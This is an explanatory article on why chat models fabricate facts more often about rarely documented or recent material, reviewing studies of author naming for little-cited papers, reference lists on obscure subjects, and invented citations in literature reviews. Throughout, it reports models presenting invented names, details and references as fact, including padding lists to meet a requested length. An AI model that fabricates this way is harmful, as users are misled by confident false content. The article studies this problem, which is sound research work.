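# Fabrication and thin evidence: why some chat models invent more about recent or obscure material

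## What it means for fabrication to rise as evidence thins

A chat model is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. Its answers are nearly always fluent, but some contain fabrication, which is specific content presented as fact that is false or has no basis, such as an invented date or the wrong authors for a real paper. Researchers mostly call this "hallucination", a word they also use for other errors, including answers that ignore an instruction or contradict themselves. Fabrication is often more common on subjects that few people have written about. The usual explanation is that models learn from written text and had little on those subjects to learn from. Whether this pattern holds depends a good deal on the model and on what the experimenters counted.

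### How a chat model comes by its answers

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. The model has no internal collection of documents to look things up in. When it answers "Florence" to a question about where Dante was born, it does so because training adjusted the parameters until "Florence" became a likely continuation. An answer produced without web search or supplied documents is called closed-book.

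The model runs the same procedure when its parameters hold nothing useful about the subject, and it still produces a next word. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of someone born in eighteenth-century France. A model can do better in training by predicting "peasant" for all such people than by storing who each one was. Although this is a reasonable guess about the group, a model that applies it to a particular person is fabricating.

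Chat models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its parameters so that each actual next token becomes a little more probable. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In the second stage, developers turn it into a chat model by training it on example conversations and then rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Most of the model's facts come from pretraining, but the second stage strongly affects what the model does when it lacks a fact. This stage can teach the model abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

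The prevalence of a fact, name or topic is how often it appears in the training data. Prevalence is extremely uneven because people write about what already interests other people. Votes on the film database IMDb illustrate this pattern. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted about 7.5 million IMDb titles by number of user votes. The top 767 titles received a third of all the votes, and the bottom third of the votes was spread over 99.94% of the titles. Text on the web has a similar distribution, with a long tail of very many facts that each appear rarely. Facts at the far end of the tail, which appear exactly once in the training data, are called singletons (some papers say "monofacts").

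Rarity matters because each appearance of a fact in training nudges the model's parameters. Ten thousand appearances nudge them repeatedly in roughly the same direction, but later updates from unrelated text can erase the effect of a single appearance.

Badhe and colleagues point out that the long tail has no single agreed definition. Theirs is broad, covering niche specialities, low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) and recent events. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Coverage is often thin for some months before that date as well, because developers collect the text before people have finished writing about recent events.

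### Three outcomes and three claims

Each response a model gives to a set of questions is correct, an abstention or a fabrication, so the three shares add up to 100%. These categories are a little rough, because a lucky guess counts as correct and a half-right answer must be put in one of the three categories (Sun and colleagues count it as wrong). But they are enough to separate three claims that people often treat as one.

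The accuracy claim is that models answer correctly less often as prevalence falls. The fabrication claim is that they also invent answers more often, because abstentions don't increase enough to make up for the drop in correct answers. The confidence claim is that a model's confidence, whether expressed in words or measured inside the model, falls less than its accuracy does.

The claim that fabrication rises is different from the claim that accuracy falls, as the hypothetical figures below illustrate. Accuracy drops from 80% on well-known facts to 20% in both rare cases, which differ only in how often the model abstains instead of fabricating an answer.

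| Invented example | Correct | Abstained | Fabricated | Fabricated, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Fabricated, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 80% | 5% | 15% | 75% | 16% |
| Rare facts, abstention stays at 5% | 20% | 5% | 75% | 94% | 79% |
| Rare facts, abstention rises to 70% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% as evidence thins and its abstention rate stays at 5%, fabrication rises from 15% to 75%. If abstention instead rises to 70%, fabrication falls to 10%. The three shares add up to 100%, so fabrication rises only when abstention rises by fewer points than accuracy falls.

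An experimenter can also erase the distinction by accident, by giving models no way to decline. Incorrect answers then tend to be fabrications, so the test's design turns a fall in accuracy into a rise in fabrication. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) required models to reply with a list of names when asked who wrote various papers. They acknowledge that their rates may overstate how often an assistant that is free to decline would give false authors.

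The confidence claim also needs its own evidence. It concerns calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The model in the table that learned to abstain is right on 84% of the well-known facts it answers (80 out of 95) and 67% of the rare ones (20 out of 30). If it sounds 84% sure in both cases, the confidence claim is true of it even though it fabricates less than before. A model could also attempt nearly every rare question, give each answer 21% confidence, and be right 21% of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but most tests would score it as fabricating very often.

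### Choosing a denominator

The last two columns of the table matter because published "hallucination rates" use different denominators. Sun and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 specialist questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide by the questions the model did not answer correctly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) includes a rate whose denominator is attempted answers, which excludes abstentions.

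In the invented example, this choice is enough to reverse the finding. For the model that abstains more on rare facts, fabrications fall from 15% to 10% of all questions and from 75% to 12.5% of the questions it failed to get right, but rise from 16% to 33% of attempted answers. Someone estimating how many fabrications a day's questions will produce should use the share of all questions, while someone deciding whether to believe a single answer needs the share of attempts.

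Dividing fabrications by the number of questions not answered correctly measures how often a model fabricates when it lacks the answer. This rate is useful for comparing models, but it can hide how much more common fabrications become on obscure subjects. Suppose a model fabricates on 90% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, whether the subject is famous or obscure. If its accuracy falls from 80% on famous subjects to 20% on obscure ones, the rate stays at 90%, but the share of all questions that end in a fabrication rises from 18% to 72%.

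The rates are also easy to misread because they exclude the questions a model answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Those rates apply to the remaining 61% of questions, so GPT-5 gave false answers to about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 to about 39%.

The newest models' results are very different. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, is 67, which implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

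### Stand-ins for prevalence

Testing any of the three claims requires knowing how often each fact appears in the training data. The developers of most leading models do not publish that data, so researchers use proxies.

Counts in open corpora, the text collections that anyone can search, come closest to measuring how much evidence a model was trained on. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The method is crude. When they read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% had something relevant, and 40% were no use. But the counts hardly depended on which corpus they searched, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five collections. An open corpus is therefore probably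 a fair substitute for a secret one assembled in a similar way, at least in English. Searching for exact strings takes less computing but is less reliable, because a change of capital letters or punctuation alters the count.

Search hits come from the whole web and include many irrelevant pages. Zhong and colleagues found 49.3 million Google hits for "Is this tragic or comic", a paper by H. White with no citations. They had to discard the papers with the most hits in every citation band before using the rest.

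Citation counts are stable and easy to get, and Zhong and colleagues showed that on average they rise with both search hits and corpus counts. But they exist only for scholarly work, and they keep growing after a model's cutoff, so a paper that became famous last year looks more prevalent than it was in the training data. A citation with "et al." also counts the same as one that names every author.

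Wikipedia page views are the other common proxy. They record what people read, which only loosely matches what people write. They also measure interest in a subject rather than in a particular fact, and famous people have obscure facts about them. Kandpal and colleagues found that, among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone no longer correlated with accuracy. They counted documents, not page views, but page views probably have the same problem with rarely documented facts, where the proxy matters most.

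### The first measurements, 2022 and 2023

Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts with accuracy on trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about ten thousand. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare things, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder.

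The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained it again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. Both versions did badly on questions that had few documents to begin with. This is good evidence that prevalence causes accuracy, but it doesn't show whether prevalence affects fabrication, because the scoring looked for an exact match with the right answer and counted both "I don't know" and a confident invention as wrong.

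In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues, working at the same time, used page views to measure popularity. They built PopQA, about 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right and the much smaller GPT-Neo 6B got 15%, so a larger model helped very little. Those models are now several generations old, and the figures are of historical interest. An exception the study found has held up better. Accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to showed no clear trend with popularity, apparently because a model can often guess the country from the name. This study, too, tested only the claim about accuracy.

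In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun and colleagues tested whether models fabricate more about obscure entities. They wrote 18,171 questions about popular, middling and obscure entities, told 16 models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident, and counted those replies separately from wrong answers. Accuracy fell between popular and obscure entities for both of the models they examined most closely, from 40.3% to 19.0% for GPT-4 and from 16.2% to 6.1% for Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta. Llama's wrong answers rose from 30.3% to 38.6% of all questions because its abstentions barely increased (53.5% to 55.3%), while GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 15.9% because its abstentions jumped from 36.4% to 65.1%.

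The fabrication claim was true of one model but not another on the same questions. This wasn't just because GPT-4 was the better model. Flan-T5 11B, a small model that got 4.2% of the questions right, also fabricated less in the tail (16.5%, down from 23.7%) because it declined to answer most of the time. Badhe and colleagues describe a strong inverse correlation between a fact's frequency and the hallucination rate, which is too strong a generalization for these results.

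GPT-4's figures look less favourable when the denominator includes only the answers it attempted. It declined much more often for obscure entities, but 46% of the answers it did give were wrong, compared with 37% for popular entities.

Sun and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 and Llama differed because of how each model assessed its own confidence, but they did not measure confidence, so the third claim remained untested. When they removed ChatGPT's option to answer "unsure" and checked its answers to 150 questions by hand, its rate of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points.

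## Naming the authors of little-cited papers

Scientific papers are convenient for studying the link between prevalence and error because anyone can check who wrote them. Zhong and colleagues used citation counts as a proxy for prevalence and measured how badly models do on rarely cited papers.

The dataset began as a random sample of 10 million records from the Open Academic Graph, a Microsoft database of scholarly work, with citation counts from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Keeping only English journal and conference papers with 1 to 20 authors, and discarding faulty records, left 1.92 million papers. Most are obscure. The median paper has 7 citations, 37% have two or fewer, and only 178 have more than 4,096.

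A simple random sample would have contained almost no famous papers, so the researchers sorted the papers into 13 bins by citation count, each roughly twice as wide as the one before. They sampled up to 100 papers from each bin in each of eight fields, for a total of 9,108. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked who wrote it, without letting them look anything up. All three models are more than a year old, so the exact error rates matter less now than how they change with citation count.

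Citation counts were a better guide to how much text mentions a paper among highly cited papers than among little-cited ones. After the researchers removed outliers, the average number of Google hits stayed at about three in every bin up to 128 citations, then climbed to 282 in the highest. Counts in OLMo 2's training text, an open corpus of 6.1 trillion tokens, rose more steadily, from an average of 0.02 matches per paper to 661. So a paper with 3,000 citations almost certainly has more text about it than one with 30, but it is less clear that a paper with 30 has more than one with 3.

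### Scoring a list of names

An author list can be partly right, so the main error measure counts names. It divides the wrong and missing names by all the distinct names in the two lists. With M matching names, H wrong ones and U missing ones, the formula is:

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

Suppose Ahmed, Brandt and Castillo wrote a paper, and a model names Ahmed and Dufour as its authors. The two lists contain four distinct names. Dufour is wrong, and Brandt and Castillo are missing, so the error is 3/4.

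The measure runs from 0 for a perfect list to 1 for a list with no correct names. It doesn't distinguish invented names from omitted ones. A model that answered only "Ahmed" would score 0.67 without inventing anything. A model that declined to answer would score 1, the same as one that made up every name. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report the share of a model's names that are wrong, which is 1/2 in the earlier example.

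### Error falls as citations rise, but mostly near the top

For papers with 0–2 citations, the average error was above 0.98 for all three models. For papers in the most-cited group, it was 0.364 for GPT-4o, 0.362 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Error fell as citations rose in all 24 combinations of field and model. The rank correlation between citations and error was weakest for GPT-4o on materials science (−0.23) and strongest for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude on computer science (−0.55 for both).

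The models improved mainly on papers with more than 64 citations. Averaged over the three models, 98% of the author names were wrong for papers with 0–2 citations, and 93% were still wrong for papers with 33–64. The error rate fell to 58% at 1,025–2,048 citations and 24% above 4,096. Nine papers in ten have 64 citations or fewer, so the models were nearly useless at naming authors for most scientific papers.

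A regression that also controlled for field, year, number of authors and title length gave a similar result. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of error by 34–36%. An error rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so a 35% cut brings the odds to 5.85 to 1, or an error rate of about 85%.

Earlier studies of references reported better results. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found that models including GPT-4 often accurately recalled who wrote the real papers they cited. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, reported that GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. But the models in these studies chose which papers to cite, and models tend to cite papers they know.

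### Padded lists

The models often gave too many names. For single-author papers, they gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them wrong, so they named the real author only about one time in five. For papers with eleven or more authors, they gave 10 names, 7 of them wrong.

The models added more extra names in fields where large teams are normal. For single-author papers, they gave an average of 3.1 names in medicine and 2.1 in mathematics. They seem to have guessed a typical author list for the field, much as someone might guess that an unknown person in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. The wrong names were also typical of the literature. Chinese names made up 17.3% of them, close to the 16.2% share among all author names in the dataset.

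Adding extra names inflates the error on short author lists. A model that correctly named a paper's only author but added two more names would have an error of 0.67. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it asked for "authors" in the plural and its six worked examples averaged almost five names each, though two had a single author.

An author's position in the list also mattered. Among answers with at least one correct name, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. This fits the prevalence explanation, since a citation to "Ahmed et al." repeats only the first author's name. But the comparison is confounded, because only papers with large teams have a tenth author.

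### Picking the right list

A model might fail to name a paper's authors because it never learned them, or learned them but can't produce them on request. Zhong and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes by giving GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same papers. The options were the true author list and three false lists of equal length, made up of random authors from the same field.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so Zhong and colleagues rescaled the results to put guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100%. For papers with 0–2 citations, GPT-4o picked the right author list about 84% of the time, or 79% after rescaling. When it had to write the list itself, its score on those papers (one minus the error) was under 1%. They conclude that the failures are mainly in retrieval, meaning the model has the information but can't get it out.

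That conclusion is doubtful for the least-cited papers, because the false lists may have been easy to rule out. A field as broad as medicine covers hundreds of specialities, and a random list mixes people from many of them. Real teams usually share a speciality and often a country. GPT-4o could have chosen correctly by associating one name with the topic in the title, or by noticing which list looked like a real team. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tests for clues of this kind by giving models a title and abstract and asking them to rank five candidate authors. Its researchers had first let models name authors freely, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

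Models also seem unlikely to have memorized these papers. Zhong and colleagues searched OLMo 2's corpus for the title and first author of 499 papers with 0–2 citations and found almost none of them. The search misses a lot, and GPT-4o had different training data, but no model can recall an author list that its training data didn't contain.

To address the worry about clues, Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with harder false lists. In one version, they replaced one name in the true list with a random author from the same field. In the other, they kept the first author and replaced one co-author with someone who had written a different paper with that first author. (For single-author papers, the false options were three of the author's collaborators.) The table gives GPT-4o's scores, with recognition corrected for chance.

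| Citations | Writes the list itself | Random false lists | One random name changed | One collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Above 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Changing one random name made almost no difference for the least-cited papers. This would be good evidence of memory if the options didn't give the answer away. Suppose the true list is "Ahmed, Brandt, Castillo" and the false lists are "Dufour, Brandt, Castillo", "Ahmed, Evans, Castillo" and "Ahmed, Brandt, Fischer". Each false list contains a name that appears in no other option, while every name in the true list appears in other options too, so someone who had never heard of the paper could work out the answer. NCCPA, which certifies physician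 assistants in the United States, calls this clue "convergence" and warns against it in *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a handout on writing exam questions. The clue disappears if a paper has one author, or if all three false lists change the name in the same position.

Nobody knows whether GPT-4o used it. Models can learn to exploit answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to answer questions from the options alone, and it got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test where guessing gets 10%. But Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on commonsense questions and found no sign that they relied on such shortcuts when they could also see the question. Their result is less reassuring here because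 the title of an unknown paper gives a model much less to go on than a commonsense question does. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) recommends reporting how well models do without the question. Zhong and colleagues report no such control, although it would only mean removing the title.

Swapping in a collaborator cut recognition of the least-cited papers from 79% to 53%, so about a third of the original recognition depended on the false names being implausible. The 53% is well above chance, and some of it is probably real memory. But some may come from other clues, since the repeated-name clue can survive in papers with three or more authors, and the substitute may work with the first author on some other topic.

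Models can recognise facts they can't recall, even without outside clues. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers. At some points they judged statements well above chance but almost never answered correctly themselves. More training usually closed the gap, so it seems more accurate to call such facts half-learned than stored but out of reach.

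The retrieval explanation works better for facts that are merely unpopular. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their sample of Wikipedia pages. Given the text leading up to a fact, Gemini 3 Pro could supply 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the unpopular ones. Of the facts it supplied, it could consistently answer questions about 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the unpopular ones without reasoning first. Letting it reason before answering raised recall of the unpopular facts by 20 percentage points.

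Even an unpopular Wikipedia page is much easier for a model to learn than an uncited paper, because many other sites copy Wikipedia. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason before answering, had an error above 0.98 on papers with 0–2 citations. If the model had stored the author lists, reasoning should have helped it recall more of them. Zhong and colleagues didn't run DeepSeek-R1 without its reasoning, so this is only a hint that the knowledge is missing for the most obscure papers.

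### Signs of prevalence inside the model

Zhong and colleagues also looked for signs of a paper's prevalence inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers fitted a probe, in this case a linear regression, to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

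The probe explained about 60% of the variation among papers it had not been fitted to (R² of 0.615 for Qwen and 0.585 for Mistral). A regression on the title's text explained 13%. After the researchers removed what the title regression explained, the probe still reached an R² of 0.52 for Qwen and 0.48 for Mistral. So the models' internal states distinguish well-known papers from obscure ones before the first name appears, perhaps through features like those that respond to familiar names. Some of the signal could still be general knowledge about which subjects attract citations, because a large model extracts more information from a title than a regression on simple text features does.

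The signal also tracks error. Qwen's average error was 0.994 among the tenth of papers that the probe rated least prevalent and 0.843 among the top tenth. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. They estimated that 67% of the link between citations and error passes through the internal signal for Qwen, and 52% for Mistral. These figures don't establish that the signal causes the errors, because citations are a noisy measure of what was in the training data. If the hidden state is a better measure, it would account for much of the link even if it had no effect on error.

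To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the hidden state directly (steering). They calculated the average difference between hidden states for papers the model got right and papers it got wrong, then pushed the state towards the "wrong" side while the model answered 50 questions it normally got right. Error rose from 10% to 70% for Qwen and from 36% to 82% for Mistral. Mistral's starting rate is oddly high for papers it supposedly knew. Random pushes of the same size also raised error substantially, to between 30% and 48% for Qwen and about 50% for Mistral. Pushing along the probe's direction, which the researchers had derived from citations, raised it to 58% for Qwen and 64% for Mistral.

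The extra damage suggests that these directions matter for recall. But steering the opposite way did not help the models name authors they had got wrong. This is consistent with the models not having stored those names, though steering is crude enough that it could have failed for other reasons.

### No way to decline

If a model detects that a paper is obscure before it answers, it could in principle decline. This experiment couldn't show whether the models would, because the prompt allowed only a list of names. The results are therefore strong evidence for the accuracy claim but much weaker evidence for the fabrication claim.

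In their defence, Zhong and colleagues point out that the share of wrong names follows the same trend as the main error measure. That is true, but the prompt forced the models to give those names too. They also tried two rewordings of the prompt on DeepSeek-R1, one stressing care and the other scholarly authority. The correlation with citations hardly changed, but neither rewording changed the task. The padding with extra names is better evidence of a tendency to invent, because the prompt allowed a model to give only one name.

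Zhong and colleagues leave testing an explicit "unknown" option to future work, though it could change the results a great deal for some models. Sun and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 declined to answer far more often on obscure subjects. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, which refused most questions about facts that few people write about, such as old lottery numbers.

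## Listing references on obscure topics

People more often ask a model for references on a subject than ask who wrote a paper they can name. Listing references is easier in one respect, because the model can pick the papers it cites most reliably, and a popular subject has plenty of those. On an obscure subject, it may be able to cite only two or three accurately. If the user asked for ten, the model has to return a short list or make up the rest.

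In May 2026, researchers reported how the quality of models' reference lists varies with the subject and the model. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 subjects, without access to outside sources. They estimated how much literature each subject has by counting matching works in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. The counts ranged from 8.6 million for "energy" to 32 for "school dropout prevention in rural areas".

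An automated service called SourceVerify then compared the details of more than 8,900 references with published records. A confirmed detail raised a reference's authenticity score, an unconfirmed one added nothing, and a contradicted one counted as −1. Another model scored relevance as 1 if the reference was on the subject, 0.5 if it was partly on it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score. A low quality score can therefore mean an invented paper, a real paper with the wrong details, or a real paper about something else.

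The lead author co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in its success. To guard against this, the other four authors checked the service by rating 288 references themselves, and the team published the open models' references for others to reanalyse. In those ratings, SourceVerify never passed an invented reference as real. It failed to confirm the paper in 17 of the 153 ratings where a person judged it real, and all 17 citations contained a mistake. The scores therefore slightly understate the models' accuracy. If the published records are patchier for obscure subjects, the scores would understate accuracy most there and so exaggerate the effect of obscurity.

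### A curve for size and frequency

The researchers fitted a curve to the results of 16 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, and S is the number of works on the subject in OpenAlex. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when z is 0 and flattens out at both ends. All 16 models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

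The researchers list model sizes in billions, and the curve makes sense only if P is in that unit. If P were a plain count of parameters, the first term would be 13.3 for the 1-billion-parameter model, and the curve would predict nearly perfect references on every subject, but the model actually scored 0.08.

Take Llama 3.1 405B on climate change, which has 1.22 million works. The sum is 1.48 × 2.61 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19, or about 1.47, and σ(1.47) is 0.81. The same calculation gives these predictions for other sizes and subjects:

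| Subject (works in OpenAlex) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1.22 million) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Microfinance loan repayment (1,341) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

According to the curve, moving to a subject with a tenth as many works lowers quality about as much as halving the size of the model.

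Size explained 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency explained a further 18%. The remaining 40% reflects everything else, including how developers chose the training data and what they did after pretraining. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and come from the same company, yet they averaged 0.61 and 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, averaged 0.05 when it answered without reasoning first. The curve describes a tendency across many models but is a poor guide to any one of them. The published margins of error for its coefficients are also too narrow, because the researchers treated 384 combinations of model and subject as independent even though each model supplied 24 of them.

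### Signal and noise

The shape of the curve comes from superposition, the idea that a neural network can store more concepts than it seems to have room for. Suppose the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states. A hidden state of 5,000 numbers has room for only 5,000 directions at right angles. To store a million concepts, the model must use directions that overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a little of many others. Random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so this interference shrinks as models grow.

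On this account, a model recalls something when its signal stands out from the noise. The signal gets stronger with each appearance in the training data, so rare concepts are the first to be lost when a model is small. If the signal grows as a power of S and the noise falls as a power of P, the logarithm of their ratio is a constant plus multiples of log P and log S, which is the expression inside σ.

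The researchers offer this as a motivation for the curve, not a derivation of it, and the three numbers came from fitting the results. Nobody measured interference inside the 38 models, and the researchers had to assume that OpenAlex counts track how often a subject appears in training data they couldn't see. An S-shaped curve also fits other explanations, because any process in which larger models learn more, and learn common things first, would probably produce something similar.

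### From templates to real papers

The researchers divide the curve into a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. On the floor, models fill in templates. SourceVerify could confirm 22 of Llama 3.2 1B's 215 references. Eight of the model's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared as an author in all 24 subjects. These are probably common names the model uses to fill a slot, much as other models padded author lists with names typical of the field.

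On the ramp, quality rises steadily with model size and frequency, and models often attach wrong details to real papers. SourceVerify found no support for 42% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 18% of those from a Llama with 70 billion parameters, and 13% of those from Llama 3.1 405B. These shares are closer to a fabrication rate than the quality score is. The larger models also named less-cited papers. The median real paper named by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

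The gains level off near the ceiling. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the best average score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. The researchers estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer subject, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations to many times the size of the largest model used to fit the curve.

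### How much depends on the subject

DeepSeek V4 Pro does not get steadily worse as subjects get rarer, despite those two scores. Across all 24 subjects, the rank correlation between its quality and the number of works was 0.02. The researchers suggest that a model this accurate leaves little variation for frequency to explain. That explanation is weaker for xAI's Grok 3, which averaged 0.69 and had a correlation of −0.04. Every other model had a positive correlation, and the median was 0.55, so frequency matters for most models but evidently not for all.

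Rare subjects have fewer papers to cite, as well as less training text. Ten references on rural dropout prevention would be nearly a third of the 32 matching works, while a model listing papers on energy can choose from millions. Models choose famous papers when they can. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Some of the drop in accuracy on rare subjects probably occurs because models run out of famous papers to cite.

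The experiment is correlational, so it can't separate these effects. Kandpal and colleagues could delete documents and retrain their model, but only developers can do that with most of these 38 models. The experiment also used one prompt throughout, which makes it hard to know whether a model lacked a reference or failed to produce it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) draws this distinction by checking whether a model that gets something wrong can answer an equivalent question correctly without further training. If it can, missing knowledge is not the problem, and the signal-to-noise account may not apply.

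Larger collections of references show big differences between fields, though with less careful measures of frequency. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. On average, 29% of the references on computational linguistics were invalid, compared with 80% of those on digital libraries. This fits the idea that models do best on the subjects people write about most. But all of Grok 4 Fast's references on artificial intelligence, one of the most written-about fields, were invalid, apparently because the model stitched them together from the examples in the prompt.

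### Invented references on three mental disorders

All 24 subjects in the 38-model experiment came from a few broad groups, and the rare ones were usually narrow versions of the common ones, so it is hard to tell whether models struggled because a subject was obscure or because the request was specific. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, varied obscurity and specificity separately, but on a much smaller scale.

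In June 2025, researchers asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered major depressive disorder, which has a large literature; binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, which has the smallest. For each condition, GPT-4o wrote a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. More than 100 trials have tested such treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

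The researchers searched for each citation in several databases and, where necessary, in the journal issue where the paper should have been. They counted a citation as real if they could trace it to a publication with a closely matching title and authors, even if other details were wrong. By that fairly generous standard, GPT-4o invented 35 of its 176 citations.

| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Invented overall |
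|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 34 real, 1 invented | 30 real, 3 invented | 6% |
| Binge eating | 30 real, 6 invented | 13 real, 11 invented | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic | 21 real, 10 invented | 13 real, 4 invented | 29% |

GPT-4o invented citations nearly five times as often for the two less-studied disorders, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, as for depression. Among its real citations, only 29% were free of errors for body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 64% for depression and 60% for binge eating. A working link didn't prove that a citation was real, because 21 of the 33 invented citations with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, linked to an unrelated paper.

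Asking for a specialised review rather than a general one had a less consistent effect. The share of invented references rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one for binge eating disorder, and from 3% to 9% for depression, but it fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. Across all three disorders, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The specialised reviews of the two less-studied disorders illustrate that the fabrication claim and the accuracy claim don't always hold together. Each review contained 13 real citations, but GPT-4o added 11 invented ones for binge eating and only four for body dysmorphic disorder, where it stopped at 17 citations, three short of the minimum. With only one review per prompt, the difference could easily be luck. The statistical tests are also less convincing than they look, because citations in a single review aren't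 independent. An early turn towards an unfamiliar subtopic can affect everything that follows.

### Asking for exactly ten

A model asked for ten references when it has learned only three can either return three, which disobeys the instruction, or invent the other seven. If 38 models had each supplied ten references on each of 24 subjects, there would have been 9,120. The researchers evaluated more than 8,900, so the models supplied at least 97% of the references requested. Even Llama 3.2 1B, which had almost no knowledge to draw on, supplied 215 of its 240.

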